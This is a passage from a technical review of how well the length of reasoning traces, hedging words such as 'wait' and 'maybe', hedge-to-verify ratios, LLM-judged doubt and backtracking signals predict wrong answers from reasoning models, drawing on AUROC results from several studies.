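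These gaps are probably inflated. The researchers limited responses to 16,000 tokens, and the 7B model averaged 11,382 tokens on AIME problems, so some traces very likely reached the limit. They also print a trace from the smaller model that, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, degenerated into a string of disconnected words, many of them "Wait". These errors are real, but a system can detect an unfinished trace simply by checking whether it ended.

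### Traces that are too short

Accuracy may be lower for very short traces as well as for long ones, a pattern that average gaps don't show. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, sampled 50 traces from DeepSeek-R1 for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and sorted each problem's traces into five bins by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell. The same pattern appeared when they rescaled lengths from 0 to 1 within each problem and averaged over all 30.

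Multiplication gave a similar result, but only at intermediate difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 always multiplied numbers of up to six digits correctly, whatever the length of its trace, and almost always failed on numbers longer than twelve digits. For numbers of seven to eleven digits, accuracy rose and then fell considerably as traces lengthened.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) describes the same dependence on difficulty. It measures each trace's length in standard deviations from the average length of correct traces for the same question. On questions that the model sometimes solved, accuracy peaked near that average or slightly below it. On easy questions, accuracy dropped slightly for very long traces, and on the hardest questions it stayed low at every length. Length can predict little when a model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, because the outcomes barely vary.

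The way the study standardises length may create part of the peak. It computes the average and spread from right answers only, which places right answers close to zero by construction but does not constrain wrong ones. With few right answers per question, accuracy would then appear to peak near zero even if it were unrelated to length. Marjanović and colleagues avoided this by rescaling length with each problem's shortest and longest traces, whether right or wrong.

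The studies agree that accuracy falls for unusually long traces, but whether it also falls for unusually short ones is unsettled. On mathematics, Hassid and colleagues' shortest traces from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better than random ones, which is hard to reconcile with a marked fall in accuracy among short traces. If accuracy does fall at both ends, AUROC understates how well length can predict errors, because it is high only when a score rises steadily with the chance of error.

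### Questions with the same difficulty rating

Devic and colleagues tested the objection by comparing problems of the same rated difficulty, rather than by sampling many answers per question. They gave OpenThinker2-32B 10,000 problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset whose difficulty levels come from repeated ratings by GPT-4o. Within every level, trace length still predicted errors better than chance, as did the model's stated confidence.

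This is weaker evidence than a within-question comparison, because problems that GPT-4o rates as equally hard may not be equally hard for OpenThinker2. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that other measures, such as expert ratings or the time people need, might correlate more closely with trace length. Their result rules out GPT-4o's ratings as the full explanation, but difficulty measured another way could still be.

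### A comparison with human solvers

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) shows how differences between questions can hide or reverse differences between attempts. It compares human response times with the trace lengths of six open reasoning models on three sets of problems. The main set, H-ARC, has 400 visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule and fill in a grid.

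Wang's first measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the average log length of wrong and right attempts, divided by their standard deviation. For the four models with enough data on H-ARC, d ranged from 1.47 to 3.13. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, those values correspond to AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.99. For people, d was −0.10, so wrong attempts took slightly less time than right ones.

These figures mix easy and hard puzzles. To separate them, Wang fitted a regression with item fixed effects, which gives every puzzle its own baseline:

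log(length) = baseline for the puzzle + baseline for the solver + β · (1 if right, 0 if wrong)

The coefficient β then measures how much longer or shorter correct attempts are than wrong ones on the same puzzle. For the models, β was −0.27, so correct attempts had about 24% shorter traces. For people, it was +0.24, so correct attempts took about 27% longer. Some people gave up quickly and failed, while others kept working and succeeded.

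A related calculation separates the association within puzzles from the association between them. Among people, right attempts at the same puzzle took longer, but puzzles that people usually solved took less time. These effects nearly cancelled, which explains the overall d of −0.10. Among the models, right traces were about 21% shorter than wrong ones on the same puzzle, and traces on a puzzle that every model solved would be about 70% shorter than on one that none solved. In this dataset, difficulty explains much more of the variation in length than success on a given puzzle does.

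Even the smaller effect may partly reflect difficulty. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang compared different models on the same puzzle rather than repeated attempts by one model. A puzzle can be hard for QwQ-32B but easy for DeepSeek-R1, and that difficulty alone may cause QwQ-32B to write a long trace and fail.

The pattern also varied with the task. On INTUIT, which asks for physical and social inferences from short stories, the models' traces were about 28% shorter when the answer was right than when it was wrong. On a set of relational reasoning problems, they were about 36% longer when the answer was right. The relational reasoning result is too fragile to support either conclusion, because each model made only five to eight errors and the effect changed sign when Wang fitted people and models together.

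### Does the training method create the gap?

Difficulty can't explain why one model writes longer traces on its failed attempts at the same question. A quirk of reinforcement learning might. Developers have trained many reasoning models with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of n answers to each question and compares their rewards. If r is the reward for an answer, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong, then the answer's advantage is

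A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. Leaving out two terms that keep each update small, GRPO maximises

(1/n) · Σ over answers [ (1/t) · Σ over tokens ( A · new probability / old probability ) ]

where t is the number of tokens in the answer. Dividing by t spreads the same total reward or penalty over all the tokens in an answer.

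Suppose two of four sampled answers are right, giving each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If one wrong answer has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000, each token receives a weight of −1/1,000 in the short answer and −1/10,000 in the long one. Training therefore discourages the tokens of the long wrong answer one-tenth as strongly. Among right answers, it favours the tokens of short ones. Over many updates, wrong answers could become long and right answers short even if length had no connection to how the model reasons.

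Devic and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by length, tests this explanation. Across ten datasets, the average AUROC of length for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO. The improvement remained without the bias, so the bias can't be its only cause.

But the improvements are so small that the experiment can't establish where the rest of the length signal comes from in models where it is strong. Much of the average improvement comes from one dataset, TriviaQA. Without it, the average score rose by about 0.02 under either algorithm, and after Dr. GRPO the score fell on two of the other nine datasets. OpenThinker2-32B, by comparison, averaged 0.728.

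Skywork-OR1-32B, a larger model, was also trained without the division by length, and Devic and colleagues report an even clearer separation between its right and wrong traces. However, Skywork-OR1 could have inherited the bias, because it started from a model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO. Althoubi's high MATH-500 figures for Gemma-3 are harder to explain by this bias, because Althoubi describes Gemma-3 as a model without reasoning training.

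Later training can weaken the signal, whatever creates it. In *m2sv*, fine-tuning open models on the map task improved their accuracy but compressed their traces towards a short, fixed length, so length no longer increased with difficulty as it did in Gemini 3 Pro. Training for brevity does not always have this effect. *Correct, Concise and Complete* reports that its methods shortened both right and wrong traces, but wrong answers still tended to have longer ones on all three of its datasets. A developer who relies on length should therefore check after each round of training that it still predicts wrong answers.

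### Predicting errors and causing them

A long trace may accompany a wrong answer because the model was already failing to solve the problem, or because the extra reasoning caused the error. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that both happen in DeepSeek-R1. In some long traces, the model takes a wrong approach and keeps trying until it gives up. In others, it finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it while checking, and ends with a different one. Stopping earlier would help only in the second case.

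Researchers can't tell from observed lengths how common each case is, so they have changed length directly. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) used prompts such as "Wait & think" to make models continue reasoning. Accuracy rose at first, then fell once the added reasoning passed a threshold. The study attributes much of the early gain to greater variation among answers rather than better reasoning.

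An invented example shows how variation alone could produce this pattern. Suppose a model's answers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and any answer between 1.5 and 2.5 counts as right. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 0.1% of answers are right. The share rises to 6% at a standard deviation of 1 and 12% at 2, then falls to 7% at 5. The centre of the curve stays at 0 throughout, so the model has not improved in any useful sense.

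The study covers only mid-sized models and lists 32-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models as future work. In a later experiment, which Wang cites, Vankov and colleagues (2026) found that raising the reasoning-effort setting changed accuracy little in five of six tasks.

Experiments that shorten traces give similar results. Marjanović and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning at fixed token budgets on the school-level word problems in GSM8K and made it answer immediately. Without a limit, it averaged 1,388 tokens. They could remove nearly half of its output without substantially reducing accuracy, so much of the text on these easy problems was unnecessary but did not hurt accuracy.

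Hassid and colleagues instead varied the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on three sets of QwQ-32B traces for the same 1,000 questions, using the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten traces per question. Average accuracy on mathematics was 57.9% with the shortest traces, 56.0% with the longest and 56.3% with random ones. The differences are in the direction expected if long traces do some harm, but they are far smaller than the accuracy gap between the shortest and longest traces that a single model writes. That would make sense if long traces are mostly a symptom of difficulties the model already has.

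None of these experiments settles the question. Wang proposes a more direct one, in which the same model would attempt the same problem many times with randomly assigned token budgets, and researchers would compare the success rates. Because the budgets would not depend on how difficult an attempt was, the comparison would isolate the effect of the budget.

The advice against forcing a model to continue does not mean that reasoning models should always write less, since a budget that is excessive for one question may be too small for another. Marjanović and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence against giving models more computation on harder problems.

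### Warnings and choosing among attempts

A warning based on trace length can work even if length only reflects question difficulty and doesn't cause errors. In the worked example at the start, a cut-off of 5,000 tokens flags all ten answers to the hard question, and seven of them are wrong.

Information about the individual attempt is harder to use in a warning, because the length of a single trace doesn't show whether it is unusually long for that question. Nemotron-Super-49B averaged 11,100 tokens on its wrong answers to easy mathematics problems and 11,400 on its right answers to medium ones, so a trace of about 11,000 tokens is a bad sign on an easy problem but normal on a medium one. To tell these cases apart, a system would have to estimate the usual length of a successful trace on that question, either from the question's wording or by generating more attempts.

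A system that already generates several attempts at a question can compare the lengths of their traces. If length reflected only the question's difficulty, choosing the shortest trace would be no more accurate than choosing at random.

Hassid and colleagues based a method on the differences in length between attempts at the same question. It starts several attempts in parallel, stops them all once the first few have finished, and takes a majority vote among the finished ones. Waiting for only one attempt worked well when computation was limited, and with Nemotron-Super-49B it matched an ordinary majority vote among all attempts with up to 40% fewer tokens. With larger budgets, the ordinary vote did better in the other three models. Waiting for three attempts did better than the ordinary vote at every budget tested on mathematics and took up to 33% less time.

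## Hesitation words: "wait", "hmm" and "maybe"

Words such as "wait" and "maybe" may show whether a long trace reflects doubt or just a long calculation. Counting them takes almost as little computation as measuring length, because a program only has to search the trace for a list of words. The results depend heavily on which words are listed and how the program uses the count.

### Counts, densities and ratios

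The simplest measure is the number of hesitation markers in a trace. Dividing it by the length of the trace gives a density, usually per 1,000 characters. A more elaborate measure compares hesitation with checking by dividing the number of hesitation markers by one plus the number of words such as "check" and "verify". Adding one prevents division by zero.

These measures can rank the same two traces differently. Suppose a model has to decide whether 91 is prime, and one invented trace reads:

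> Maybe 91 is prime. It is odd, and 3 does not divide it. Perhaps 7 does. Check: 7 × 13 = 91. Verify: 70 + 21 = 91. So 91 is not prime.

Another is much shorter and reaches the wrong answer:

> 91 is odd, so it is probably prime.

| | Longer trace (right) | Shorter trace (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation markers | 2 | 1 |
| Checking words | 2 | 0 |
| Characters | 133 | 35 |
| Markers per 1,000 characters | 15.0 | 28.6 |
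| Markers ÷ (checking words + 1) | 0.67 | 1 |

The longer trace contains more hesitation words, although its answer is right. Density and the ratio both correctly flag the shorter trace's answer as wrong. If the shorter trace had another 65 characters with no expressions of doubt or checks, the two measures would disagree, because its density would drop to 10, below that of the longer trace, but its ratio would still be 1.

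The measures also differ in how much they depend on length. If a model uses hesitation markers at a steady rate, the raw count simply grows with the trace, while the density stays the same. The ratio lies between the two. With a hesitation markers and b checking words per token, a trace of L tokens has a ratio of about

aL / (bL + 1)

This is close to aL, the raw count, for short traces and levels off at a/b for long ones.

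Researchers don't agree on which words express doubt. Wang, who compared models with human solvers, put "wait", "actually" and "hmm" on one list. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) treated "wait" and "actually" as typical of self-correction, and "maybe" and "I'm not sure" as typical of doubt. In their data, traces with self-correction were right somewhat more often than other traces, while traces with doubt were wrong more often. Counting "wait" and "maybe" together may therefore mix a sign of a right answer with a sign of a wrong one.

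A word list also can't account for context. In a probability problem, for example, "likely" may be part of the subject matter and not express doubt.

### How well the words predict errors

Counting a single word can help predict wrong answers. Devic and colleagues counted the occurrences of one word, often "maybe", in each trace and got an average AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.728 for trace length. However, they chose the word after seeing which answers were right, so the result looks better than it would on new questions. If 50 words each had a true AUROC of 0.70, and each estimate had an independent random error of about 0.015, we would expect the highest estimate to be about 0.73 by chance.

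A 2025 study of lexical hints of accuracy by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also found that hedging words were associated with wrong answers. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) report in *SELFDOUBT* that accuracy was lower when a trace contained such words, and that the largest drop was 40% in relative terms.

Pandey and colleagues developed the ratio described above, which they call the hedge-to-verify ratio:

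ratio = h / (v + 1)

where h is the number of hedging words and phrases in the trace and v is the number of checking ones. They built the two dictionaries without using any information about which answers were right.

They first asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that a speaker uses when unsure and 50 that a speaker uses when testing an answer. They kept the words that at least three of the models gave in at least three of their five replies. The researchers converted each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar meanings close together, and dropped words far from their group's average, including "hmm", which the models had listed as a checking word. The ten words closest to each average became the seeds. The hedging seeds include "possibly", "maybe", "presumably" and "seems", and the checking seeds include "check", "reassess" and "verifying".

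Next, they adapted the dictionaries to each reasoning model, because models differ in the phrases they favour. From 90 of a model's traces, they took every phrase of one to three words that occurred in at least nine traces, and calculated

Δ = similarity to the checking seeds − similarity to the hedging seeds

Phrases with a Δ well above zero went into the checking dictionary, and those with a Δ well below zero went into the hedging dictionary. The program ignores the rest.

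The procedure needs no answer key, but it relies on human judgement because the researchers set the cut-offs for Δ separately for each model after looking at the scores. When they multiplied all the cut-offs by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, the AUROC of the ratio varied by 12.6 points, more than twice its average advantage over length.

They tested the ratio on all 21 combinations of seven models and three benchmarks. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BBH, a collection of 27 kinds of puzzle that range from sorting words to tracking objects. On average, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.696 for trace length and 0.745 for verbalized confidence. Semantic entropy, which required ten samples per question, scored 0.741.

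Only summaries of the traces were available for three of the seven models. The next table averages the results for the other four, which are two sizes of Qwen3 and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

| Benchmark | Hedge-to-verify ratio | Trace length |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The ratio did much better than length on BBH and MMLU-Pro but no better on GPQA-Diamond, possibly because the first two benchmarks have more varied tasks. Sorting a list of words may take a long trace even when it is easy, so on a benchmark that mixes such tasks with short ones, length reflects the kind of task as well as its difficulty. The ratio would be less affected because long routine tasks add few hedging words. GPQA-Diamond contains only science questions, so the kind of task would affect length less there.

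The ratio's advantage shrinks when a system also has the model's stated confidence. Pandey and colleagues combined the ratio with confidence the same way Devic and colleagues had combined length with confidence. The new combination averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.775 for length plus confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. For the four models with full traces, the difference was larger, at 0.032, and significant.

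### Traces without any hedging words

The program in *SELFDOUBT* found no hedging words in 1,384 of 5,455 traces (25.4%), and 96.1% of the answers in those traces were right. Overall accuracy was about 80.5%, so about 75% of the answers in the other traces were right.

These figures also show that a hedging word by itself is a poor warning. About 95% of the wrong answers had at least one in the trace, but so did about 70% of the right ones. For any yes-or-no signal, the AUROC is

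AUROC = ½ + ½ · (share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged)

which here gives only 0.63. The absence of hedging is more informative than its presence. When Pandey and colleagues set aside the traces without hedging, the ratio's AUROC on the others was 0.698. Verbalized confidence scored 0.718 on the same traces, so much of the ratio's strength comes from the cases in which it is zero.

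Traces without hedging are probably shorter than average, so a useful comparison is the accuracy of the shortest quarter of traces. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for trace length, an AUROC of 0.696 and an overall accuracy of 80.5% imply that about 92% of the answers in that quarter would be right. This estimate is rough because it applies an average over 21 combinations to the pooled traces. If it is close, the answers selected by the no-hedging rule contain about half as many errors as those selected by an equally selective rule based on length.

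The pooled figure also mixes models that hedge at very different rates. Only 4% of Qwen3-4B's traces had no hedging words, compared with 10% for Qwen3-14B and 26% to 30% for the two gpt-oss models. The share was just over half for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast, two of the models that showed only summaries, and together they supplied 831 of the 1,384 traces without hedging words. Part of the gap between 96% and 75% may therefore be a difference between models. Still, accuracy on the traces without hedging words was at least 90% in six of the seven models. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had only seven such traces, and four were right.

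Pandey and colleagues then rechecked the 54 answers in this group that the benchmarks had marked wrong. One annotator attributed 30 of them to faulty grading or answer keys and 16 to ambiguous questions, leaving 8 clear errors. Accuracy rises to 99.4% if only those 8 count as errors, or to 98.3% if the ambiguous cases count too.

This correction could only raise accuracy, because the annotator did not re-examine the 1,330 answers marked right. The annotator also did not check errors in traces that contained hedging. If faulty grading and ambiguity were equally common there, correcting them would raise the accuracy of those traces by about three points too. The uncorrected 96.1%, which the researchers treat as the main result, is fairer to compare with other figures.

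But that figure is based on only one trace per question, so it isn't evidence that hedging predicts whether an individual attempt is correct. A model may write "maybe" less often when the question is easy.

### Is hedging just length?

Long traces tend to contain more instances of "wait" and "maybe", so a raw count could predict errors only because length does. Althoubi makes this argument in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, a count of words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" had an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500. Correcting for length lowered the AUROC to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

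The correction for length ranks all traces by length and by number of hedging words, then fits a line that predicts a trace's hedging rank from its length rank. The corrected score is the difference between the actual and predicted hedging rank, so a trace counts as doubtful only if it contains more hedging words than is usual for its length. In this test, such traces were no more likely to end in a wrong answer.

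Dividing the count by length instead gave an AUROC of 0.611, down from the uncorrected 0.815 that the paper reports in this comparison. Althoubi takes the drop as further evidence that the count depends on length, but 0.611 is still above chance. Density may still partly reflect length. If hedging becomes more frequent as a trace goes on, longer traces will have higher densities, and density will predict errors partly because length does.

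Althoubi reports the corrected figure for only one other model, Gemma-3-12B, and it is hard to interpret. The raw count was already useless as a predictor, at 0.467, and the correction lowered it to 0.148. Taken literally, the corrected figure is a strong signal in the opposite direction, with wrong answers containing much less hedging than right ones of the same length.

The AUROC of 0.148 may be a side effect of the method. If most of this model's responses contain no hedging words, subtracting the count expected for their length ranks those responses by length alone, with the longest ranked as the least doubtful. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model on MATH-500, so the reverse order would have an AUROC of 0.107, which is not far from 0.148.

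Althoubi's second argument comes from a linear model that combined six signals, including length and hedging. The model gave hedging a weight close to zero in most cases, and Althoubi reads this as independent evidence that the hedging count adds nothing to length. But for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the weight on length was also close to zero, at −0.015 compared with −0.029 for hedging, because sample agreement and the probe received nearly all the weight. For Qwen3-32B, the weight on hedging was not negligible, at 0.160 compared with 0.218 for length.

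Controlling for trace length shows whether a hedging count improves on predicting errors from length alone, but not which of the two is more closely tied to the errors. If each "wait" leads to another passage of reasoning, hesitation makes the trace longer, and controlling for length also removes the effect of hesitation. Controlling for hesitation instead could make length seem predictive only because longer traces contain more hesitation. This hardly matters for a system that already measures length, where the only question is whether the hedging count improves the prediction.

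Other results suggest that it sometimes does. Wang compared hedging in right and wrong traces with a regression that allowed for length, the model and the puzzle:

markers per 1,000 characters = baseline for the puzzle + baseline for the model + γ · log(words) + β · (1 if right, 0 if wrong)

On H-ARC, the set of visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more markers per 1,000 characters than right traces of similar length (β = −0.43), or about nine more in a trace of 20,000 characters. The difference was statistically significant, even allowing for the eight such tests that Wang ran. Before the adjustment for length, wrong traces had more markers per 1,000 characters in all five models with enough data.

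On the relational reasoning problems, the estimated gap was larger, at 0.82 markers, but not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.82 fewer markers in wrong traces to 2.45 more. This task produced so few errors that the result is compatible with either no effect or a strong one. Wrong traces differed more clearly in repetition, with a share of repeated five-word sequences 7.4 percentage points higher than in right traces. Repetition can inflate a raw count of markers, because a model stuck in a loop writes the same "wait" again and again.

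As with trace length, Wang's comparison is between models, so a puzzle may simply have been harder for the model that hedged. The result doesn't contradict Althoubi's, because Althoubi tested a single model on mathematics, while Wang tested several models on visual puzzles and used a different list of words. On present evidence, length accounts for nearly all of what a raw count of hesitation words can predict in Qwen3-8B's mathematics, while hedging adds a modest amount on some other tasks.

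The hedge-to-verify ratio's performance is also hard to explain by length alone. The ratio had a higher AUROC than length in 10 of the 12 tests with full traces, and a noisy copy of length would not normally do better than length itself. The additional information could still be about the question. Pandey and colleagues did not compare traces of similar length, so we don't know how much of the ratio's advantage would remain if length were held constant.

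### Doubt as judged by a language model

Nyandwi and colleagues had a language model read each trace and decide whether it expressed doubt, ambiguity or confusion, rather than counting words. They collected 15,282 responses on six benchmarks from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight of the models worked with text alone and seven also worked with images. The models included both reasoning and non-reasoning ones, in matched pairs where possible.

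The judge, GPT-4o, marked nine behaviours in each response as present or absent. For each behaviour, the researchers then calculated what they call its lift:

lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

The text models answered 51.4% of questions correctly when the trace acknowledged doubt and 65.3% when it did not, a difference of 13.9 points. For the models that also handled images, accuracy was 16.1 points lower when the trace acknowledged doubt. In another test, seven frontier models answered the GPQA-Diamond questions, and their accuracy was 23.2 points lower when their visible responses acknowledged doubt.

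The judge's doubt label is a weak predictor of wrong answers, despite its lift of −13.9 points. The judge found doubt in 30.8% of the wrong text traces and 20.1% of the right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.55. Among the reasoning models alone, the shares were 49.7% and 34.9%, and the AUROC was 0.57. A yes-or-no label treats one "maybe" the same as fifty, which is probably why it does worse than a count.

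The label was more informative in models that rarely express doubt. On the three text benchmarks, the judge found it in 25% to 53% of responses from reasoning models and 4% to 10% of responses from other models. The lift was −14.5 points for the reasoning models and −24.4 points for the other models. Training that makes a model write "maybe" more often may make the word less informative.

Length and complexity don't fully explain the association. When Nyandwi and colleagues grouped responses by complexity, doubt had a negative lift in every group, for both text and image models. But each group still mixed different questions and models.

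To compare attempts at the same problem, the researchers sampled eight traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking on each of 250 MATH-500 problems. On 222 of the problems, some traces contained expressions of doubt and others did not. Traces with expressions of doubt were right an average of 0.6 percentage points more often on these problems (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +3.4 points). For this reasoning model, expressions of doubt did not help distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

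For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, doubting traces were 9.4 points less accurate than other traces on the same problem, and the interval for this difference excluded zero. For the matching pair of image models, tested on a visual mathematics benchmark, the differences were 1.7 and 0.4 points, both too small to distinguish from zero.

The −13.9-point figure covers eight models and three benchmarks, while the +0.6-point figure covers one model and one benchmark, so the difference between them can't be read simply as the share of the signal that came from question difficulty.

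The within-question average may also understate any effect. In what appear to be the same traces, 1,751 of 1,989 answers were right, so the model probably solved many problems in all eight attempts. Each of those problems adds a zero to the average, because traces with and without doubt were equally accurate. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation gave large differences for several other behaviours.

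The judge, GPT-4o, saw the correct answer along with the trace, which could have influenced its labels. This seems likely for one behaviour, confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning. GPT-4o found it in 84.7% of right text traces but only 0.6% of wrong ones, which separates the two far more cleanly than any other signal described here. Labels for doubt should be less affected because they depend on explicit wording. GPT-4o also agreed fairly well with three other judge models about doubt, with kappa values between 0.71 and 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

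### When doubt and error come apart

Hesitation words can appear in the step that corrects a mistake. In the invented trace about multiples of 3 and 5, "wait" introduces the correction, so a program that treats the word as a sign of error would penalise the trace.

Doubt can also come after the answer is settled, as in DeepSeek-R1's 85 unnecessary steps on the domain of log x². If a model writes "wait" before each new check, such a trace will have a right answer but a high raw count, and perhaps a high density too. The hedge-to-verify ratio handles this case better, provided the model uses recognisable checking words.

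How often doubt begins after the answer is settled depends on what "settled" means. Nyandwi and colleagues recorded where in the text a reasoning model committed to its answer, which was on average 79% to 94% of the way through the trace. Doubt and three other behaviours nearly always first appeared before that point, on average 27% to 35% of the way through.

Zhai and colleagues measured the first point where the model could answer correctly. This point comes much sooner, with 91% of the text still to follow in successful traces from QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. If doubt first appears about a third of the way through those traces too, most of it comes after the model could already have answered correctly.

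Hesitation after the first complete answer is useful evidence, so a program shouldn't ignore it. Marjanović and colleagues observed DeepSeek-R1 wrongly rejecting a right answer while checking it, and in such cases the late doubt is the sign of the error. Pandey and colleagues name the timing of self-correction and how a model's confidence changes over the trace as open questions.

Some right answers that follow a doubtful trace also deserve suspicion, because they were reached by wrong reasoning. Nyandwi and colleagues had the judge identify these lucky guesses. Among the text models, 44.9% of the traces behind lucky guesses expressed doubt, compared with 15.5% of traces with sound reasoning. A warning on a lucky guess would count as a false alarm in an AUROC, although a user might well want it.

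The opposite problem is that measured doubt can fall while the answer stays wrong. Suppose a model starts from a wrong formula, writes "maybe" four times, and then checks its result seven times with the same formula. The hedge-to-verify ratio is 4 before the checks and 4/(7 + 1), or 0.5, after them, so the trace looks far less doubtful though the answer is no better. The density of hedges also falls, because the checks add confident text. Only the raw count stays the same. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that checking phrases without real checking could distort their ratio, but they did not test how often this occurs.

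Neither hedging words nor stated confidence would have flagged any of the eight clear errors that remained after the re-examination. Their traces contained no hedging words, and the models' stated confidence in these answers averaged 97.8%. Three of the errors were in puzzles about closing brackets, where the model added one bracket too many.

Reasoning may make such mistakes more uniform. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, they matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off, and the rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten such comparisons. A model that makes the same error on every attempt may not show any hesitation in the text.

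The amount of doubt in a trace depends on the prompt. Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B-Thinking to express doubt at every step. On MATH-500, the share of responses with acknowledged doubt rose from 55% to 98%, while accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. Another prompt told the model to match its confidence to the strength of its reasoning, identify the relevant methods and notice missing information. With that prompt, doubt appeared in 34% of responses, and accuracy was 90.6%.

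Each prompt changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show that writing "maybe" makes a model less accurate. It does show that a prompt can easily change how often a model uses such words. Under the prompt that required doubt, a system that flagged every response expressing doubt would have flagged nearly all responses, and about four in five of those would have been correct answers.

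## Backtracking and abandoned steps

The word "wait" may introduce a change of course, a check, or just another sentence. Only a change of course is backtracking. Checking a result doesn't count if the model keeps the result, and neither does comparing alternatives before adopting one. An invented trace on the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20 contains all three:

> I could add the numbers one by one or pair them up. Pairing is quicker. The pairs 1 + 20, 2 + 19 and so on each make 21, and there are 20 of them, so the sum is 420. No, each pair uses two numbers, so there are only 10 pairs, and the sum is 210. The formula 20 × 21 / 2 also gives 210.

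The first two sentences compare two methods before the model has started on either, so it abandons nothing. The model backtracks when it replaces 420 with 210. The last sentence is a check, which leads to backtracking only if the model drops something as a result.

### Keyword lists and judging models

Researchers measure backtracking with keyword lists, with a second language model that judges the trace, or with a graph of the trace's steps. Keyword lists are the easiest to apply and the least accurate. Hassid and colleagues counted "but", "wait", "however", "alternatively", "not sure", "going back", "backtrack", "trace back", "hmm" and "hmmm". This list would find no backtracking in the invented trace, because the reversal there starts with "No". It would also count every "but" and "however" that doesn't mark backtracking.

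Keyword rates also depend on the style a model has learned. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions, first on traces written by a stronger model, Kimi K3, and then on its own successful traces. They measured backtracking by counting phrases from a list fixed in advance but not checked against human labels.

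Before training, every trace from Qwen3-8B contained at least one of the phrases, and the model got 1.2% of reactions right. After training on Kimi K3's traces, only 13% of its traces contained one, and accuracy was 31.0%. The later stages raised accuracy to 42.8%, but the share of traces with a phrase barely changed, at 15%. The drop in backtracking phrases comes mostly from imitation, since only 11% of Kimi K3's traces contained one. Kimi K3 had been shown the right product and told to be concise, so it had little need to backtrack.

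When Aneesh and colleagues asked the newly trained model to consider alternatives, the phrases became 2.4 times as frequent, but accuracy did not measurably improve.

A judging model can recognise a reversal regardless of its wording. Nyandwi and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, defined self-correction as revising or correcting an earlier step or claim, and labelled the testing of alternatives separately. But their yes-or-no label can't distinguish one quickly corrected slip from a long series of abandoned attempts. Judges also disagree, with kappa for self-correction between GPT-4o and three other judging models ranging from 0.53 to 0.82.

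Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measured how much of a trace revisits earlier material. They split each trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and used Llama 4 Maverick to label each piece as progress or review. Review covers reading, checking, restating, deleting or rewinding earlier material, and the review ratio is its share of the trace's characters. On 30 traces that the researchers labelled by hand, the model's labels matched theirs on about 89% of the text. The ratio counts both checking and backtracking, so a trace with repeated checks of its answer can score high even if it contains no backtracking.

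### Keyword counts in right and wrong traces

Hassid and colleagues found more of their keywords in wrong traces than in right ones, for every model and subject. The table gives the average number per trace. It omits QwQ-32B on mathematics because the published figures for wrong traces and for all traces are identical to Nemotron's and don't fit QwQ's accuracy.

| Model | Maths: right | Maths: wrong | GPQA: right | GPQA: wrong |
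|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 106 | 269 | 89 | 107 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 95 | 352 | 92 | 173 |
| QwQ-32B | – | – | 152 | 241 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 188 | 323 | 122 | 237 |

Because wrong traces are also longer, the researchers repeated the comparison within length bands. Among R1-Distill-32B's mathematics traces of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, wrong ones averaged 279 keywords and right ones 171. Wrong traces also had more keywords in nearly all the other bands for R1-Distill-32B, Nemotron and QwQ.

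DeepSeek-R1-0528, the most accurate of the four models, was the exception. On mathematics, its traces with correct answers had more keywords than those with wrong answers in six of the seven length bands. The bands don't control for difficulty, because traces of similar length can come from questions of different difficulty.

Some of the largest counts probably come from the model repeating itself in a loop rather than changing its approach. In wrong mathematics traces of more than 30,000 tokens, R1-Distill-32B averaged 1,006 keywords, or about one every 31 tokens.

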